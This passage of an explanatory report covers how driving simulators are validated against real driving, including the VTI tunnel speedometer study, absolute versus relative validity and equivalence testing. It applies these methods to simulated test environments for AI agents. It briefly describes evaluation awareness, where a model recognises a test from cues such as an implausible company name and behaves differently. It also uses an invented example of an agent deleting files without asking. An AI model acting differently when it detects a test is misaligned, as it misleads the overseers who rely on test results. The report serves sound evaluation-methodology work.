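# Removing cues to test whether simulated environments for AI agents match the real world, and what driving simulators show

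## What it means for a simulator to match reality

A driving simulator puts a person at the controls of a mock car, in front of a computer-generated road that responds to the steering wheel and pedals. Researchers use simulators to study how people drive because nobody gets hurt in a crash and every participant can face the same traffic. Carmakers use them to try out dashboards and warning systems before any road test. The results are useful outside the laboratory only if people drive in the simulator roughly as they would in a car. Validation studies test whether they do.

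Such a study can have mixed results. *Driving simulator validation studies* (Blana, 1996) describes one from VTI, the Swedish road and transport research institute, in which people drove through a newly built road tunnel and a simulated copy of it. They drove faster in the copy, but hiding the speedometer had much the same effect in both tunnels, making drivers speed up a little. The simulator would therefore give an engineer a wrong figure for how fast cars will travel through the tunnel, but a fair estimate of how much drivers depend on the speedometer.

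### Fidelity and validity

The terms for describing how well a simulator matches reality developed gradually. In *Validation of a part-task automobile driving simulator*, Wheaton, Kinslow and Krumm (1966) compared overtaking and car-following in a simulator and on the road, and distinguished "absolute" from "relative" correspondence. They found a fair amount of relative correspondence but little absolute correspondence. Blana traces the distinction between a simulator's physical and behavioural likeness to Mudd (1968) and McCormick (1970). Later authors nonetheless mostly credit both distinctions to Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982). In that study, novice and experienced drivers controlled their speed and lane position on a straight road, both in a simulator and in a real car fitted with measuring equipment.

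Physical fidelity, which many papers call physical validity, is how closely the simulator's equipment, images and motion resemble the real thing. Behavioural validity is how closely behaviour in the simulator matches behaviour in the real setting. According to *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015), most researchers consider behavioural validity the more important of the two. Face validity is how realistic the simulation seems to the people who drive it, pay for it or judge it.

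Better equipment does not reliably produce more lifelike driving. Blana holds that physical validity is at least necessary for behavioural validity, but even that looks too strong. Klüver and colleagues cite experiments in which a simulator that reproduced only 60 to 70 per cent of a car's sideways motion did better than one that reproduced all of it, on driving performance in one experiment and on perceived realism in another. In *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, Wynne, Beanland and Salmon examined 44 direct comparisons of simulated and on-road driving. They found absolute or relative validity in about half and non-valid results in a third, with no straightforward link between validity and fidelity. Face validity is not a reliable guide either. The VTI simulator looked more realistic in the tunnel study than in two earlier ones, but its overall match with real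 driving had not clearly improved.

Blaauw also distinguished two ways a simulator can match behaviour in reality. It has absolute validity for some measure, such as average speed, if the measure takes the same value in both. It has relative validity if a change of conditions shifts the measure in the simulator as it does in reality, even if the values themselves differ. Blaauw's own simulator showed good validity of both kinds for speed control, but only relative validity for lane-keeping. Blaauw attributed the lack of absolute validity to the fact that the simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel the car drift sideways.

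Researchers disagree about what "as it does in reality" requires. According to Klüver and colleagues, Blaauw originally required only that differences between conditions have the same order and direction in both settings. Several later authors also require the differences to be the same size, and Klüver and colleagues agree with them. An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose that drivers on a real road average 70 km/h with a speedometer and 73 km/h without one, and that four simulators give the results below.

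| Simulator | Speed with speedometer (km/h) | Speed without (km/h) | Absolute validity | Relative validity, same direction | Relative validity, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 73 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 78 | 81 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 78 | 88 | no | yes | no |
| D | 78 | 76 | no | no | no |

Simulator C meets the looser definition even though hiding the speedometer has more than three times the effect there that it has in real driving. The looser definition is also very easy to meet with only two conditions, because a simulator that produced only noise would get the direction right half the time. It is harder to meet with more conditions, because the simulator must put all of them in the right order.

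Other authors use definitions that fall somewhere between these, or use the words differently. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, require changes in the same direction and of "comparable amplitude". They give the example of a driver who is suddenly blindfolded and brakes both in the simulator and on the road, but with different force, and they count this as relative without absolute validity. But if the driver was not braking beforehand, the difference in braking force is a difference in the size of the effect, so the simulator lacks relative validity under the strict definition. Blana uses "absolute validity" only when the differences between conditions are about equal in size, so simulator B would be absolutely valid in her terms but only relatively valid in those of Klüver and colleagues. Readers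 therefore learn rather little from a statement that a simulator "showed relative validity" unless they know which definition it uses.

The kind of validity a study needs depends on its question. Most driving experiments compare conditions, such as whether a phone call makes people drift in their lane more than the radio does. Klüver and colleagues consider relative validity usually sufficient for these comparisons. Absolute validity is necessary when the number itself will be used. Their examples are the time a driver needs to take back control from an automated system and the threshold at which a driver assistance system should step in. The looser form of relative validity can show that a road marking slows drivers down, but not whether it slows them enough to be worth painting.

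Researchers also can't correct every simulator result by the same amount, because the direction of the error varies. Drivers went faster in the simulated tunnel than in the real one, but in *Driving simulator validation for speed research* (Godley, Triggs and Fildes, 2002), participants generally drove faster in the real car than in the simulator, although they slowed down for rumble strips in very similar ways in both.

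Even a single machine can suit one use and not another. Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*, argue that validity should be considered only in the light of a particular use, and give an example from the German Aerospace Center. Researchers there compared three displays that differed in how far away a driver could read a traffic sign. The choice of display changed how people drove as they approached a speed limit sign. At a stop sign it made no significant difference, apparently because drivers did not wait to read the sign before deciding to brake. (The stop sign result is weaker evidence than the speed limit one, since, as Himmels and colleagues themselves advise, nobody should infer validity from the mere absence of a significant difference.)

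The real drives in these studies also differed from everyday driving. The VTI tunnel had not yet opened to traffic, so participants drove through it empty. In the road test that Klüver and colleagues ran, a professional driving instructor sat beside the driver and an experimenter sat behind. Blana objects that road tests in such cars are artificial too, because people know they are being observed and are not driving their own vehicle. A simulator that matches a supervised road test may therefore not match the same person's drive to work. When Blana wrote, she knew of no study that had compared instrumented cars with ordinary traffic.

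### Cues and three comparisons

A cue is a piece of information the driver may use, such as a speedometer reading, the sound of the engine or the sideways push felt in a bend. Blana notes that drivers rarely use every available cue, and researchers did not know which ones mattered most, either on the road or in the simulator. *The validity of a low-cost simulator* (Jamson and Jamson, 2010) treats "perceptual" validity as a separate form of validity, meaning whether drivers get the sights, sounds and bodily sensations they need to judge distance and speed correctly.

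One way to find out what a cue does is to remove it and leave the rest of the environment unchanged, which is called ablation. Hiding the speedometer is an ablation, and so is switching off the moving platform under a simulator's cab. A configuration is one version of a simulator, so the same machine with its platform on and off counts as two configurations, as does the same machine with a narrow and a wide view of the road.

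With these terms it is possible to separate three comparisons that all pass under the name of validation.

The most obvious comparison is between the level of some behaviour in the simulator and its level on the road, such as average speed in a simulated tunnel and in the real one. This directly tests absolute validity. It doesn't show much about why the two numbers agree or differ, and they can agree because errors cancel out. Jamson and Jamson cite studies in which people underestimated their own speed in simulated scenes, which would tend to make them drive too fast. A driver who also slowed down because the simulator made them uneasy might end up at the right speed.

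A researcher can also compare several simulator configurations with a single real baseline. Klüver and colleagues did this at the carmaker Daimler with five simulators and one stretch of German motorway, where drivers followed another car while dialling a contact, tuning a radio or entering an address. Such a study shows which simulator comes closest to the road, but it can't isolate the effect of one cue if the simulators differ in several ways at once. In this study, the two simulators that moved were also the only ones with a 360-degree view. Even if two configurations differ only in motion, the comparison shows whether motion brings behaviour closer to that on the road, but not how drivers on the road would cope without it, because nobody can switch off the motion of a real car.

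The speedometer experiment in the tunnel removed the same cue in the simulator and in the real tunnel, then compared the two changes in behaviour. This kind of test has no standard name, so this report calls it a matched ablation. It is a special case of a test for relative validity. Most such tests change the road or the driver's task, for example by laying rumble strips or adding a phone call, whereas a matched ablation takes away a piece of information. It can therefore expose a simulator in which people reach the right speed by relying on different information than they would on the road. If the simulated road gave so poor a sense of speed that drivers relied on the speedometer alone, their average speed might look normal until the speedometer was covered, and then change far more in the simulator than on the road. The tunnel study did not find this larger change, which is some evidence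 that the simulated scene helped drivers judge their speed about as much as the real one did, even though they drove too fast in it.

Comparing two simulators with each other doesn't test whether either matches real driving. Jamson and Jamson found that drivers doing distracting tasks slowed down in both a desktop simulator and one built around a complete car. That is useful to a designer who can afford only the desktop version, but both simulators could be wrong in the same way. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, by Groeger and Murphy, gives reason to take that possibility seriously. Thirty experienced drivers used two simulators and also took an on-road test with an expert assessor. The simulators largely agreed with each other, but this was a poor substitute for a comparison with the road, because performance in them had little relation to the errors the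 assessor recorded there. Part of the gap may come from the measures, since the assessor noted driving faults while the simulators recorded things like speed, steering and reaction time.

### Simulated environments for AI agents

People who test artificial intelligence have a similar problem. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. The model receives a description of its situation and chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Other agents control robots, taking in camera images and sending out movement commands. Developers want to know how an agent will behave before they give it real customers, real files or a real robot arm, so they first put it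 in a simulated environment.

A simulated environment for robots is usually a physics simulator, a program that calculates how objects move, collide and slide and can draw what the robot's camera would see. This is the type most similar to a driving simulator. For agents that work on computers, testers often build a software sandbox, which consists of working programs on a machine cut off from the outside world and stocked with invented files, accounts or web pages. Much of a sandbox is real. It is artificial mainly in its content and because nothing done there has consequences for anyone.

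A quicker method has no working software behind the agent's tools. When the agent tries to open an inbox or search a database, a second language model writes a plausible reply. Testers can produce almost any situation this way in minutes, but the inbox exists only as text that the second model makes up, so a later reply may contradict an earlier one. For agents that serve the public, testers commonly use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play, for example, a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes. A single test may combine several of these methods, such as a simulated customer and a sandboxed shop database.

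The driving terms apply fairly easily to AI agents. A cue may be an error message, the date on a file or the wording of a customer's complaint. A test has behavioural validity if the agent does in it what it would do in real use. If the measure is how often an agent deletes files without asking, a test with absolute validity gives the same rate as real use. In a test with strict relative validity, a new safety instruction lowers that rate by as much as it would in real use.

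An agent's test score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the simulation. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) divides an agent test into three stages: the choice of tasks, the simulation of users or surroundings, and the grading. Caban proposes that the losses at each stage compound. If the stages preserved 70, 80 and 75 per cent of what the test was meant to measure, the whole test would preserve only 42 per cent. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and the percentages are illustrative. But the stages do fail separately. In one set of airline-booking tasks that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the time, and making the simulated airline more realistic would not have fixed that.

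People in a driving simulator always know that it is a simulator, but an AI agent in any kind of simulated environment may or may not work this out. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested and not in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so even a cue irrelevant to the task, such as an implausible company name, can change what the agent does.

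## How to test whether a cue has the same effect in both settings

A matched ablation needs four sets of observations: behaviour in reality with the cue and without it, and behaviour in the simulation with the cue and without it. Let Y stand for whatever the researcher measures, such as speed, and E[Y] for its average over many drives. The cue's effect in reality is

D_R = E[Y | real, cue] − E[Y | real, no cue]

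where the words after the vertical bar give the conditions of the drive. Its effect in the simulation is

D_S = E[Y | simulated, cue] − E[Y | simulated, no cue]

and the interaction is D_S − D_R. In the invented speedometer figures above, D_R is 70 − 73 = −3 km/h, meaning that the speedometer slows drivers by 3 km/h. Simulator B gives 78 − 81 = −3, so its interaction is zero. Simulator C gives 78 − 88 = −10, so its interaction is −7.

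Simulator B does well here even though everyone in it drives 8 km/h too fast, because a constant offset cancels. If a simulator adds the same amount c to every speed, then

D_S = (E[Y | real, cue] + c) − (E[Y | real, no cue] + c) = D_R

Other kinds of error do not cancel. If a simulator made people drive 10 per cent faster, the two speeds would be 77 and 80.3 km/h, and the speedometer's effect would grow from 3 to 3.3 km/h.

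The interaction also equals the simulator's error with the cue minus its error without it. Speeds in simulator C are 8 km/h too high with the speedometer and 15 km/h too high without it. Subtracting 8 km/h from every speed would therefore still leave speeds 7 km/h too high for drivers who never looked at the speedometer.

All this assumes that nothing else changes along with the cue. Researchers can ensure this by assigning drives to the two conditions at random, or by having each driver do both in varying order.

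### Four possible outcomes

A cue may affect behaviour in both settings, in neither, only in reality or only in the simulation.

The most promising result is that removing the cue has an effect in both settings, but the researcher still has to compare the direction and size of those effects. If removing it has no effect in either setting, the simulation at least hasn't made the cue artificially important. That is weak evidence that the simulation matches the real world, since people may not use the cue, or the measure may be too coarse to show that they do.

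If a cue affects behaviour only in the real world, this suggests that the simulation presents it too poorly for anyone to use, or that something else in the simulation takes its place. People may also ignore a warning in a simulation because nothing is at stake. Experiments in that simulation will underestimate the cue's effect. If a cue affects behaviour only in the simulation, behaviour there depends on something that doesn't matter outside. For example, an implausible company name could change an AI agent's behaviour by revealing that it is being tested.

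Running a separate significance test in each setting can put results in the wrong one of these four outcomes, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI agent tidies a company's files, and the unwanted act is deleting some of them without asking. The cue is a warning that the disk is nearly full. The risk ratio is the rate of deletion with the warning divided by the rate without it. The odds ratio is the odds of deletion with the warning divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the number of runs with a deletion divided by the number of runs without one.

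| Setting | Deletes with warning | Deletes without | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Simulation | 30% | 22% | 8 points | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Suppose a researcher observes these rates in 100 runs of each kind. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the warning had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-value is about 0.035 in real use and about 0.20 in the simulation, because rates nearer 50% vary more by chance. The researcher would report an effect only in real use, even though the estimated effects are identical. To compare the effects, the researcher has to test the interaction.

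### Why a non-significant interaction does not show agreement

The usual test of an interaction assumes that it is zero and looks for evidence against that. Finding none may mean that the effects are the same, or only that the study was too small to detect a difference. Cribbie, Ragoonanan and Counsell point out in *Testing for Negligible Interaction* that a researcher who hopes to find no interaction therefore does best by testing as few people as possible. Groeger and Murphy give the same warning about claims of absolute validity.

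Driving researchers have often ignored this problem. Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) searched the literature systematically for *Establishing driving simulator validity* and found that most studies inferred validity from non-significant results. In one case from Blana's review, Harms (1993) credited VTI's simulator with absolute validity for speed after a test in which the difference from the road had a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The twelve validation studies that Blana compared had 20 participants on average, and the largest had 48.

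Such numbers are especially small for detecting an interaction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of trials that test two treatments at once, quotes Byar's calculation that an interaction estimate has four times the variance of a main effect estimate. A treatment's main effect is its effect averaged over the presence and absence of the other treatment. A matched ablation has the same structure, with the setting in place of the second treatment, so a study just large enough to detect a cue's average effect would need four times as many participants to detect an interaction of the same size.

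Blana reports that Alicandri and colleagues (1986) used a significance threshold of 0.10 because they thought missing a real flaw in their simulator was worse than reporting one that wasn't there. A bad simulator is less likely to pass this test than the usual one, but a small study is still more likely to find "agreement" than a large one.

### Testing for equivalence

For an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, m, which is the smallest interaction that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true interaction is at least that large in either direction, rather than zero. The two one-sided tests procedure uses one test to rule out an interaction of +m or more and another to rule out −m or less. If both succeed at the 5 per cent level, the researcher can conclude that the interaction lies between −m and +m.

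*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes a simpler way to reach the same answer. The researcher computes a 90 per cent confidence interval for the interaction and checks whether all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 per cent rather than the usual 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 per cent chance of error at its own end. For skewed measures, such as reaction times, Cribbie and colleagues recommend building the interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the observed data, calculates the interaction in each, and takes the range that remains after leaving out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of the results.

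Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because no formula gives it. Cribbie and colleagues note that psychology has few guidelines for this, so one researcher might treat a whole standard deviation as the smallest difference that matters and another a tenth of one. They ask only that researchers justify the choice for the study at hand. In Blana's example from flying, a large experiment could find a statistically significant error in an aircraft's pitch rate that no engineer would care about, while a small one could miss an error that any test pilot would call crucial. Researchers must set the margin before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit almost any result.

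For the file-deleting agent, suppose that the margin is 5 percentage points and that each of the four cells of the table contains 500 runs. An observed rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of runs. The four groups are separate, so their variances add up:

Variance = (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 500

= (0.1056 + 0.0384 + 0.2100 + 0.1716) / 500

= 0.5256 / 500 ≈ 0.00105

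The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is the square root of this, about 0.032 or 3.2 points. A 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, or about 5.3 points. The observed interaction is 8 − 8 = 0, so the interval runs from −5.3 to +5.3 and doesn't fit inside the margin. The study therefore shows neither agreement nor disagreement, even though the estimate is exactly zero. With rates like these, a study needs at least about 570 runs per cell to pass.

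A sensible study needs more than that, because the estimate will rarely land exactly on zero. Suppose that the true interaction is zero and the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of passing. The estimate will fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80 per cent of the time, and the interval adds another 1.645. The margin must therefore be at least 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.927 standard errors wide:

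Standard error = 5 / 2.927 ≈ 1.71 points

Runs per cell = 0.5256 / 0.0171² ≈ 1,800

That makes 7,200 runs in total. If the true interaction were 2 points, which is well inside the margin, the same study would pass only about 54 per cent of the time. The researcher would need about 3,600 runs per cell to get back to 80 per cent. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed.

The cells needn't be equal in size, which helps when real runs cost more than simulated ones. In this example, 1,000 real and about 2,600 simulated runs per condition would give the same precision as 1,800 of each. Even with an unlimited number of simulated runs, the researcher would still need almost 500 real runs with the warning and as many without it.

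These figures also assume that runs are independent. Five hundred runs of the same ten tasks contain less information than 500 different tasks, just as 20 measurements from one driver contain less than one measurement from each of 20 drivers. Klüver and colleagues, who measured each driver repeatedly, warn that ignoring such clustering makes standard errors too small. In an equivalence test, that would let a simulation pass too easily. However, when the same person drives under all four conditions, personal habits largely cancel out, so a driving study can use fewer participants than the formula suggests.

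Fixing the number of runs in advance is also important, because with software it is easy to add another hundred and look again. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, checking an ordinary significance test 100 times and stopping at the first significant result produced false positives in 37.6 per cent of studies. Stopping as soon as an interval fits inside its margin creates the same kind of problem.

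### The Bayesian alternative

Himmels and colleagues recommend either equivalence tests or Bayes factors, especially when an effect appears to be absent. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A factor of 5 in favour of "no interaction" means the data were five times as likely if the interaction was zero as under the alternative. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that an interaction is absent.

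However, the researcher has to specify the alternative, and the Bayes factor can depend heavily on that choice. In the 500-run study, the observed interaction was exactly zero. If the alternative is a bell curve of possible interactions centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the Bayes factor in favour of no interaction is 1.8. With a standard deviation of 10 points it is 3.2, and with 20 points it is 6.2. The Bayes factor rises because a wider curve puts less probability on interactions near zero, where the observed one fell.

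Patra and Jha add that evidence for an interaction of exactly zero isn't evidence that the interaction is too small to matter. In a matched ablation, it is usually more useful to know whether the interaction is too small to matter. A Bayesian can address this directly by calculating the probability that the interaction lies inside the margin. If the researcher starts with no view about which interactions are more likely, that probability is about 88 per cent in the 500-run study. Reporting the probability seems more informative than reporting "failed", but the margin still has to be justified.

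Simulator researchers have begun to use Bayesian methods. Himmels and colleagues describe a study at BMW that used them to compare a real car with a simulator on questions such as how far drivers trusted partly automated driving. Czaban and Himmels (2025), in *Investigating simulator validity by using physiological and cognitive stress indicators*, compared stress on a real circuit and in a simulator, and found absolute and relative validity for only some indicators.

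### Points or ratios

In the example, the disk warning raises the deletion rate by 8 percentage points in both settings, but this triples the rate in real use and increases it by only about a third in the simulation. The simulation therefore passes the test if the researcher compares differences, but not if they compare ratios.

More data will not settle this, because the answer depends on whether effects are compared as differences or ratios. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when the effects of two risk factors simply add up, their joint effect is smaller than if they multiplied. Here, being in the simulation can be treated as one risk factor and the warning as the other. The warning raises the rate at which the agent deletes files from 4 to 12 per cent in the real setting and from 22 to 30 per cent in the simulation, an increase of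 8 percentage points in both. But it triples the real rate, and tripling the simulated rate would give 66 per cent. Equal odds ratios would require 48 per cent. Unless the baselines match or the cue has no effect, a simulation cannot match both the real difference and the real ratio.

A researcher may make this choice without noticing, by picking a statistical model. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) explains that a linear model of probabilities tests whether effects add, whereas logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, tests whether they multiply on the odds scale. With 500 runs per cell, the linear model would estimate an interaction of exactly zero, but logistic regression on the same runs would show a significant interaction, with a p-value of about 0.01.

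The issue also arises with continuous measures. Klüver and colleagues use the strict, same-size definition of relative validity, but they took logarithms of all their driving measures to satisfy the assumptions of their model. Equal differences between logarithms correspond to equal ratios between the original values. If a phone task increased drivers' sideways wandering from 20 to 24 cm on the road and from 30 to 36 cm in a simulator, their analysis would count that as agreement, since both are increases of 20 per cent.

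Whether two effects interact can depend on the scale used to measure them, a problem epidemiologists have long dealt with. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in people exposed to asbestos, tobacco or both. The separate exposures multiplied the risk by 21.7 and 10.2, so the combined risk would be 221.3 times the baseline if the effects multiplied and 30.9 times if they added up. The observed figure was 43.1, far below the first prediction and not significantly different from the second. The exposures therefore act independently on an additive scale but weaken each other on a multiplicative one.

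If removing a cue raises the rate in one setting and lowers it in the other, the two effects differ whichever scale is used. The same is true if removing the cue has an effect in only one setting. The choice of scale matters when both effects go in the same direction and the question is whether they are equally large.

Whether to compare differences or ratios depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants to know how many extra deletions to expect per thousand runs needs differences. Ratios may be more useful for predicting the effect of a safeguard when the baseline rate is much higher in the simulation than in the real setting. A safeguard that cuts the simulated rate from 22 to 10 per cent can't remove 12 points from a real rate of 4 per cent, but it might reduce that rate by a similar proportion.

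*Measuring and estimating interaction between exposures on dichotomous outcome of a population* (2015) notes that odds ratios also do not average neatly over different groups. Suppose the warning raises deletions from 20 to 50 per cent in one kind of task and from 50 to 80 per cent in another. The odds ratio is 4 in each, but pooling equal numbers of both gives rates of 35 and 65 per cent and an odds ratio of 3.4. Two settings with different mixtures of tasks could therefore have different overall odds ratios even if the odds ratio for every task were the same in both. Researchers should choose the scale and the margin before collecting data, and report all four rates so that readers can try another scale.

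### Several cues at once

A single cue may have the same effect in both settings by chance, so a more demanding test removes several cues, one at a time, and compares all the effects. Their sizes should match, as well as their order, and even a high correlation doesn't show that they do. If removing three cues has effects of 2, 4 and 8 points in the real world and 6, 12 and 24 points in simulation, the correlation is perfect but each simulated effect is three times the real one.

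A single summary of the pattern can also hide a serious mismatch. Cribbie and colleagues simulated an experiment with two rows and four columns of groups, in which six of the eight true averages were zero and the two at opposite corners were 11. An overall test declared the interaction negligible about 60 per cent of the time, even though one of the comparisons within the table was larger than the test was supposed to tolerate. They therefore test each comparison separately and claim overall agreement only if every one passes. (Klüver and colleagues instead judged the pattern by the share of variance that the interaction explained.)

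At least one of the cues should be a control that has no effect in reality, such as the colour of the car's upholstery. If removing or changing it alters behaviour in the simulator, people there may be reacting to any change at all, which makes the effects of the other cues harder to trust. Groeger and Murphy describe a related idea, discriminant validity, in which measures show no relationship where theory predicts none. The control needs its own equivalence test in each setting, because a non-significant result doesn't establish that it has no effect.

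Testing several cues also increases the risk of error, by an amount that depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that every cue agrees, and requires every test to pass, does not need to correct for multiple tests to control the risk of false agreement. However, a good simulator is then more likely to fail. If it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass all five only 33 per cent of the time.

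A researcher who wants to identify which cues have the same effect in both settings and which don't needs to correct for multiple tests. Patra and Jha calculate that 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, and the Holm method controls the same risk with less loss of power. Other, less strict procedures limit the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, and may suit an exploratory study of dozens of cues.

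### Cues and measures that test very little

A cue with a tiny real effect is easy to match. If the disk warning raised real deletions by only 1 point and the margin was 5 points, a simulation would be within the margin whether the warning did nothing or had five times its real effect. Even in the main example, where the real effect is 8 points, any simulated effect between 3 and 13 points is within a 5-point margin. A 2-point margin would be more convincing, but it would take more than 11,000 runs per cell. Researchers can avoid some of these runs by choosing cues that they already know have large real effects.

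Floor and ceiling effects are harder to spot. A measure is at its floor when it can hardly go any lower and at its ceiling when it can hardly go any higher. If the simulated agent deleted files in 97 per cent of runs without a warning, the warning could raise that rate by at most 3 points. It would then seem to matter much more in reality than in the simulation, even if the agent were equally sensitive to it in both.

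The opposite mistake is more likely when the agent almost never deletes files in either setting. Removing the cue will then barely change the deletion rate in either setting, and the confidence interval will be narrow, so the simulation will pass an equivalence test in percentage points almost automatically. On the odds scale, the same few deletions would give a very wide interval, making it obvious that the data contain too little information. Klüver and colleagues had this problem when they measured distracted driving by counting how often drivers left their lane, a standard measure. Drivers stayed in their lane throughout 87 per cent of the observations, so the researchers instead measured how much the car's position in the lane varied. If there is no such continuous measure, a researcher can run a small pilot and adjust the task in both settings until the unwanted act is neither very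 rare nor nearly universal.

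## Removing the same cue on the road and in the simulator

The VTI tunnel study is a rare case in which researchers removed the same cue in a real car and in a simulator. Törnros (1998), in *Driving behaviour in a real and a simulated road tunnel*, describes how 20 people drove through the real tunnel and through a copy of it in VTI's simulator. Participants could see the speedometer on some drives but not on others, and the tunnel wall was sometimes on their left and sometimes on their right. Both the real and the simulated car had a manual gearbox and a steering wheel on the left. Harms and colleagues had already presented the study in 1996.

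### The speedometer and the tunnel wall

In a summary of the 1996 paper, Blana reports that people drove about 8 km/h faster in the simulator than in the real tunnel, whether or not they could see the speedometer. Without it, they averaged 84.7 km/h, apparently in the simulator, which would mean about 77 km/h in the tunnel. The speed limit was 70 km/h.

The size of the speedometer's effect is less certain. Törnros reports that drivers went slightly faster without the speedometer, by a similar amount in both tunnels. But Blana warns that the average speeds VTI published for its three validation studies do not match VTI's graph of them, and she redrew the graph from the published numbers. An error of 2 km/h would matter little for a gap of 8 km/h, but it could double or eliminate the measured effect of the speedometer.

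Another experiment, by Noguchi in 1990, suggests how large an effect to expect from covering the speedometer. Drivers chose their own speed on closed roads, and in all 14 comparisons they drove faster with the speedometer covered, by 3 km/h on average. The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans briefly describes the study in *Driver Performance* (1991), a chapter from Science Serving Society.

An effect of 3 km/h is hard to compare across settings with 20 drivers. Suppose that a researcher works out, for each driver, how much more the speedometer mattered in the simulator than in the tunnel, and that the average of these differences is zero. If they had a standard deviation of 4 km/h, the 90 per cent confidence interval would extend about 1.5 km/h each way. The simulated effect could then be anywhere from half the real one to one and a half times as large. With a standard deviation of 8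 km/h, the interval would extend about 3.1 km/h each way, and the study could not distinguish a simulator in which the speedometer did nothing from one in which it mattered twice as much as on the road. (These standard deviations are invented.)

The study is better evidence that the simulated tunnel did not leave drivers dependent on the speedometer. But free driving is an easy test of their sense of speed, because drivers can hold a comfortable speed without knowing what it is. They do much worse when they have to produce a particular speed. The Science Serving Society chapter describes a 1966 experiment in which Denton covered the speedometer and asked drivers to double or halve their speed. When they tried to double 30 mph, they reached only 44 mph on average, and when they tried to halve 60 mph, they slowed only to 38 mph. Errors of 16 and 8 mph would be much larger effects for a simulator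 to reproduce than a change of 3 km/h.

People drove about 8 km/h faster in the simulated tunnel than in the real one, whether or not they could see the speedometer. If they drove too fast only because the picture made them feel slow, seeing the speedometer should have reduced the gap. Perhaps they seldom looked at it, or perhaps they knew their speed and did not mind, since a crash would not hurt them. Blana suggests that the wide road and lack of other traffic may have contributed, but the real tunnel was also wide and empty.

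The tunnel wall had a larger effect, at least relative to how precisely people steer. In both the simulator and the real tunnel, drivers kept about 40 cm closer to a wall on their right than to one on their left. This makes sense in a car with the driver's seat on the left, where a wall on that side is closer to the driver. Törnros also found that the difference in speed between lanes was similar in the two settings. As with speed, the levels differed even though the effects matched, and drivers stayed somewhat further from the nearest wall in the real tunnel. Their position varied about equally in both settings on straight sections, but in a curve it varied somewhat more in the simulator.

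Several matching effects are more convincing than one, but they cover only the cues that VTI varied. Blana compared VTI's three validation studies and noticed that people drove at much the same speed in the simulator each time, although the first two studies used an ordinary country road and the third used a three-lane tunnel. Their speeds on real roads were less consistent, even between the two studies that used the same road. She suspected that drivers chose their simulator speed with little regard to the type of road. Harms and colleagues had a related worry, that some "critical but unnoticed source of variance" was affecting speed and lane position both in the simulator and on the road, and could make validation studies unreliable.

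### Taking away sight and sound in a real car

Blindfolding a driver is unsafe, so in 1970 Evans blindfolded passengers and asked them how fast the car was going. According to the Science Serving Society chapter, passengers who could see and hear normally judged ordinary driving speeds with average errors of less than about 5 km/h, and blindfolded passengers had no systematic error either. When Evans restricted their hearing, they underestimated the speed by about 8 km/h. Milosevic found a similar effect in 1986. Other experiments on sound have given conflicting results, so 8 km/h is only a rough guide.

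This gives simulator designers a reason to reproduce engine, wind and tyre noise accurately. If the noise is missing or too quiet, people may underestimate the simulated car's speed. They won't necessarily drive 8 km/h faster, because estimating speed as a passenger is a different task from choosing it as a driver.

Evans also showed people a silent film shot from the passenger seat of the same car. They underestimated its speed about as much as the passengers with restricted hearing had. A silent film is a very crude simulator, so this comes close to a matched ablation of sound, with one of the four conditions missing:

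| Setting | With sound | With little or no sound |
|---|---|---|
| Real car | no large systematic error | about 8 km/h too low |
| Film | not tested | similar underestimate |

If viewers had judged the speed accurately when the film had a soundtrack, the missing sound would explain the whole error. If they had still underestimated it, something about the picture would also have contributed. The similar results in the right-hand column don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they show only that people's estimates from the film and in the car were similar without sound.

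In the film experiment, people at the back of the auditorium judged the speed to be about 11 per cent higher than people at the front did. A picture reproduces the original perspective at only one viewing distance, and from further back the motion looks faster. A simulator with a badly placed screen could therefore distort speed even if the image was sharp.

Roadside scenery also affects drivers' speed. In a 1974 experiment by Shinar, McDowell and Rockwell, drivers without a speedometer tried to keep to 60 mph. They averaged 57 mph on an open stretch of road and 53 mph on a tree-lined stretch, presumably because the nearby trees made them feel they were going faster. Leaving trees out of a simulator to save computing power may therefore raise drivers' speeds by a few miles an hour.

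A later experiment from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to separate sight from bodily motion. In *In-car speed estimations with real, virtual, and no view*, 17 people sat in the front passenger seat and estimated speeds between 20 and 60 km/h under four conditions:

- They looked out of the window of the moving car.
- They watched a live video of the road in the moving car.
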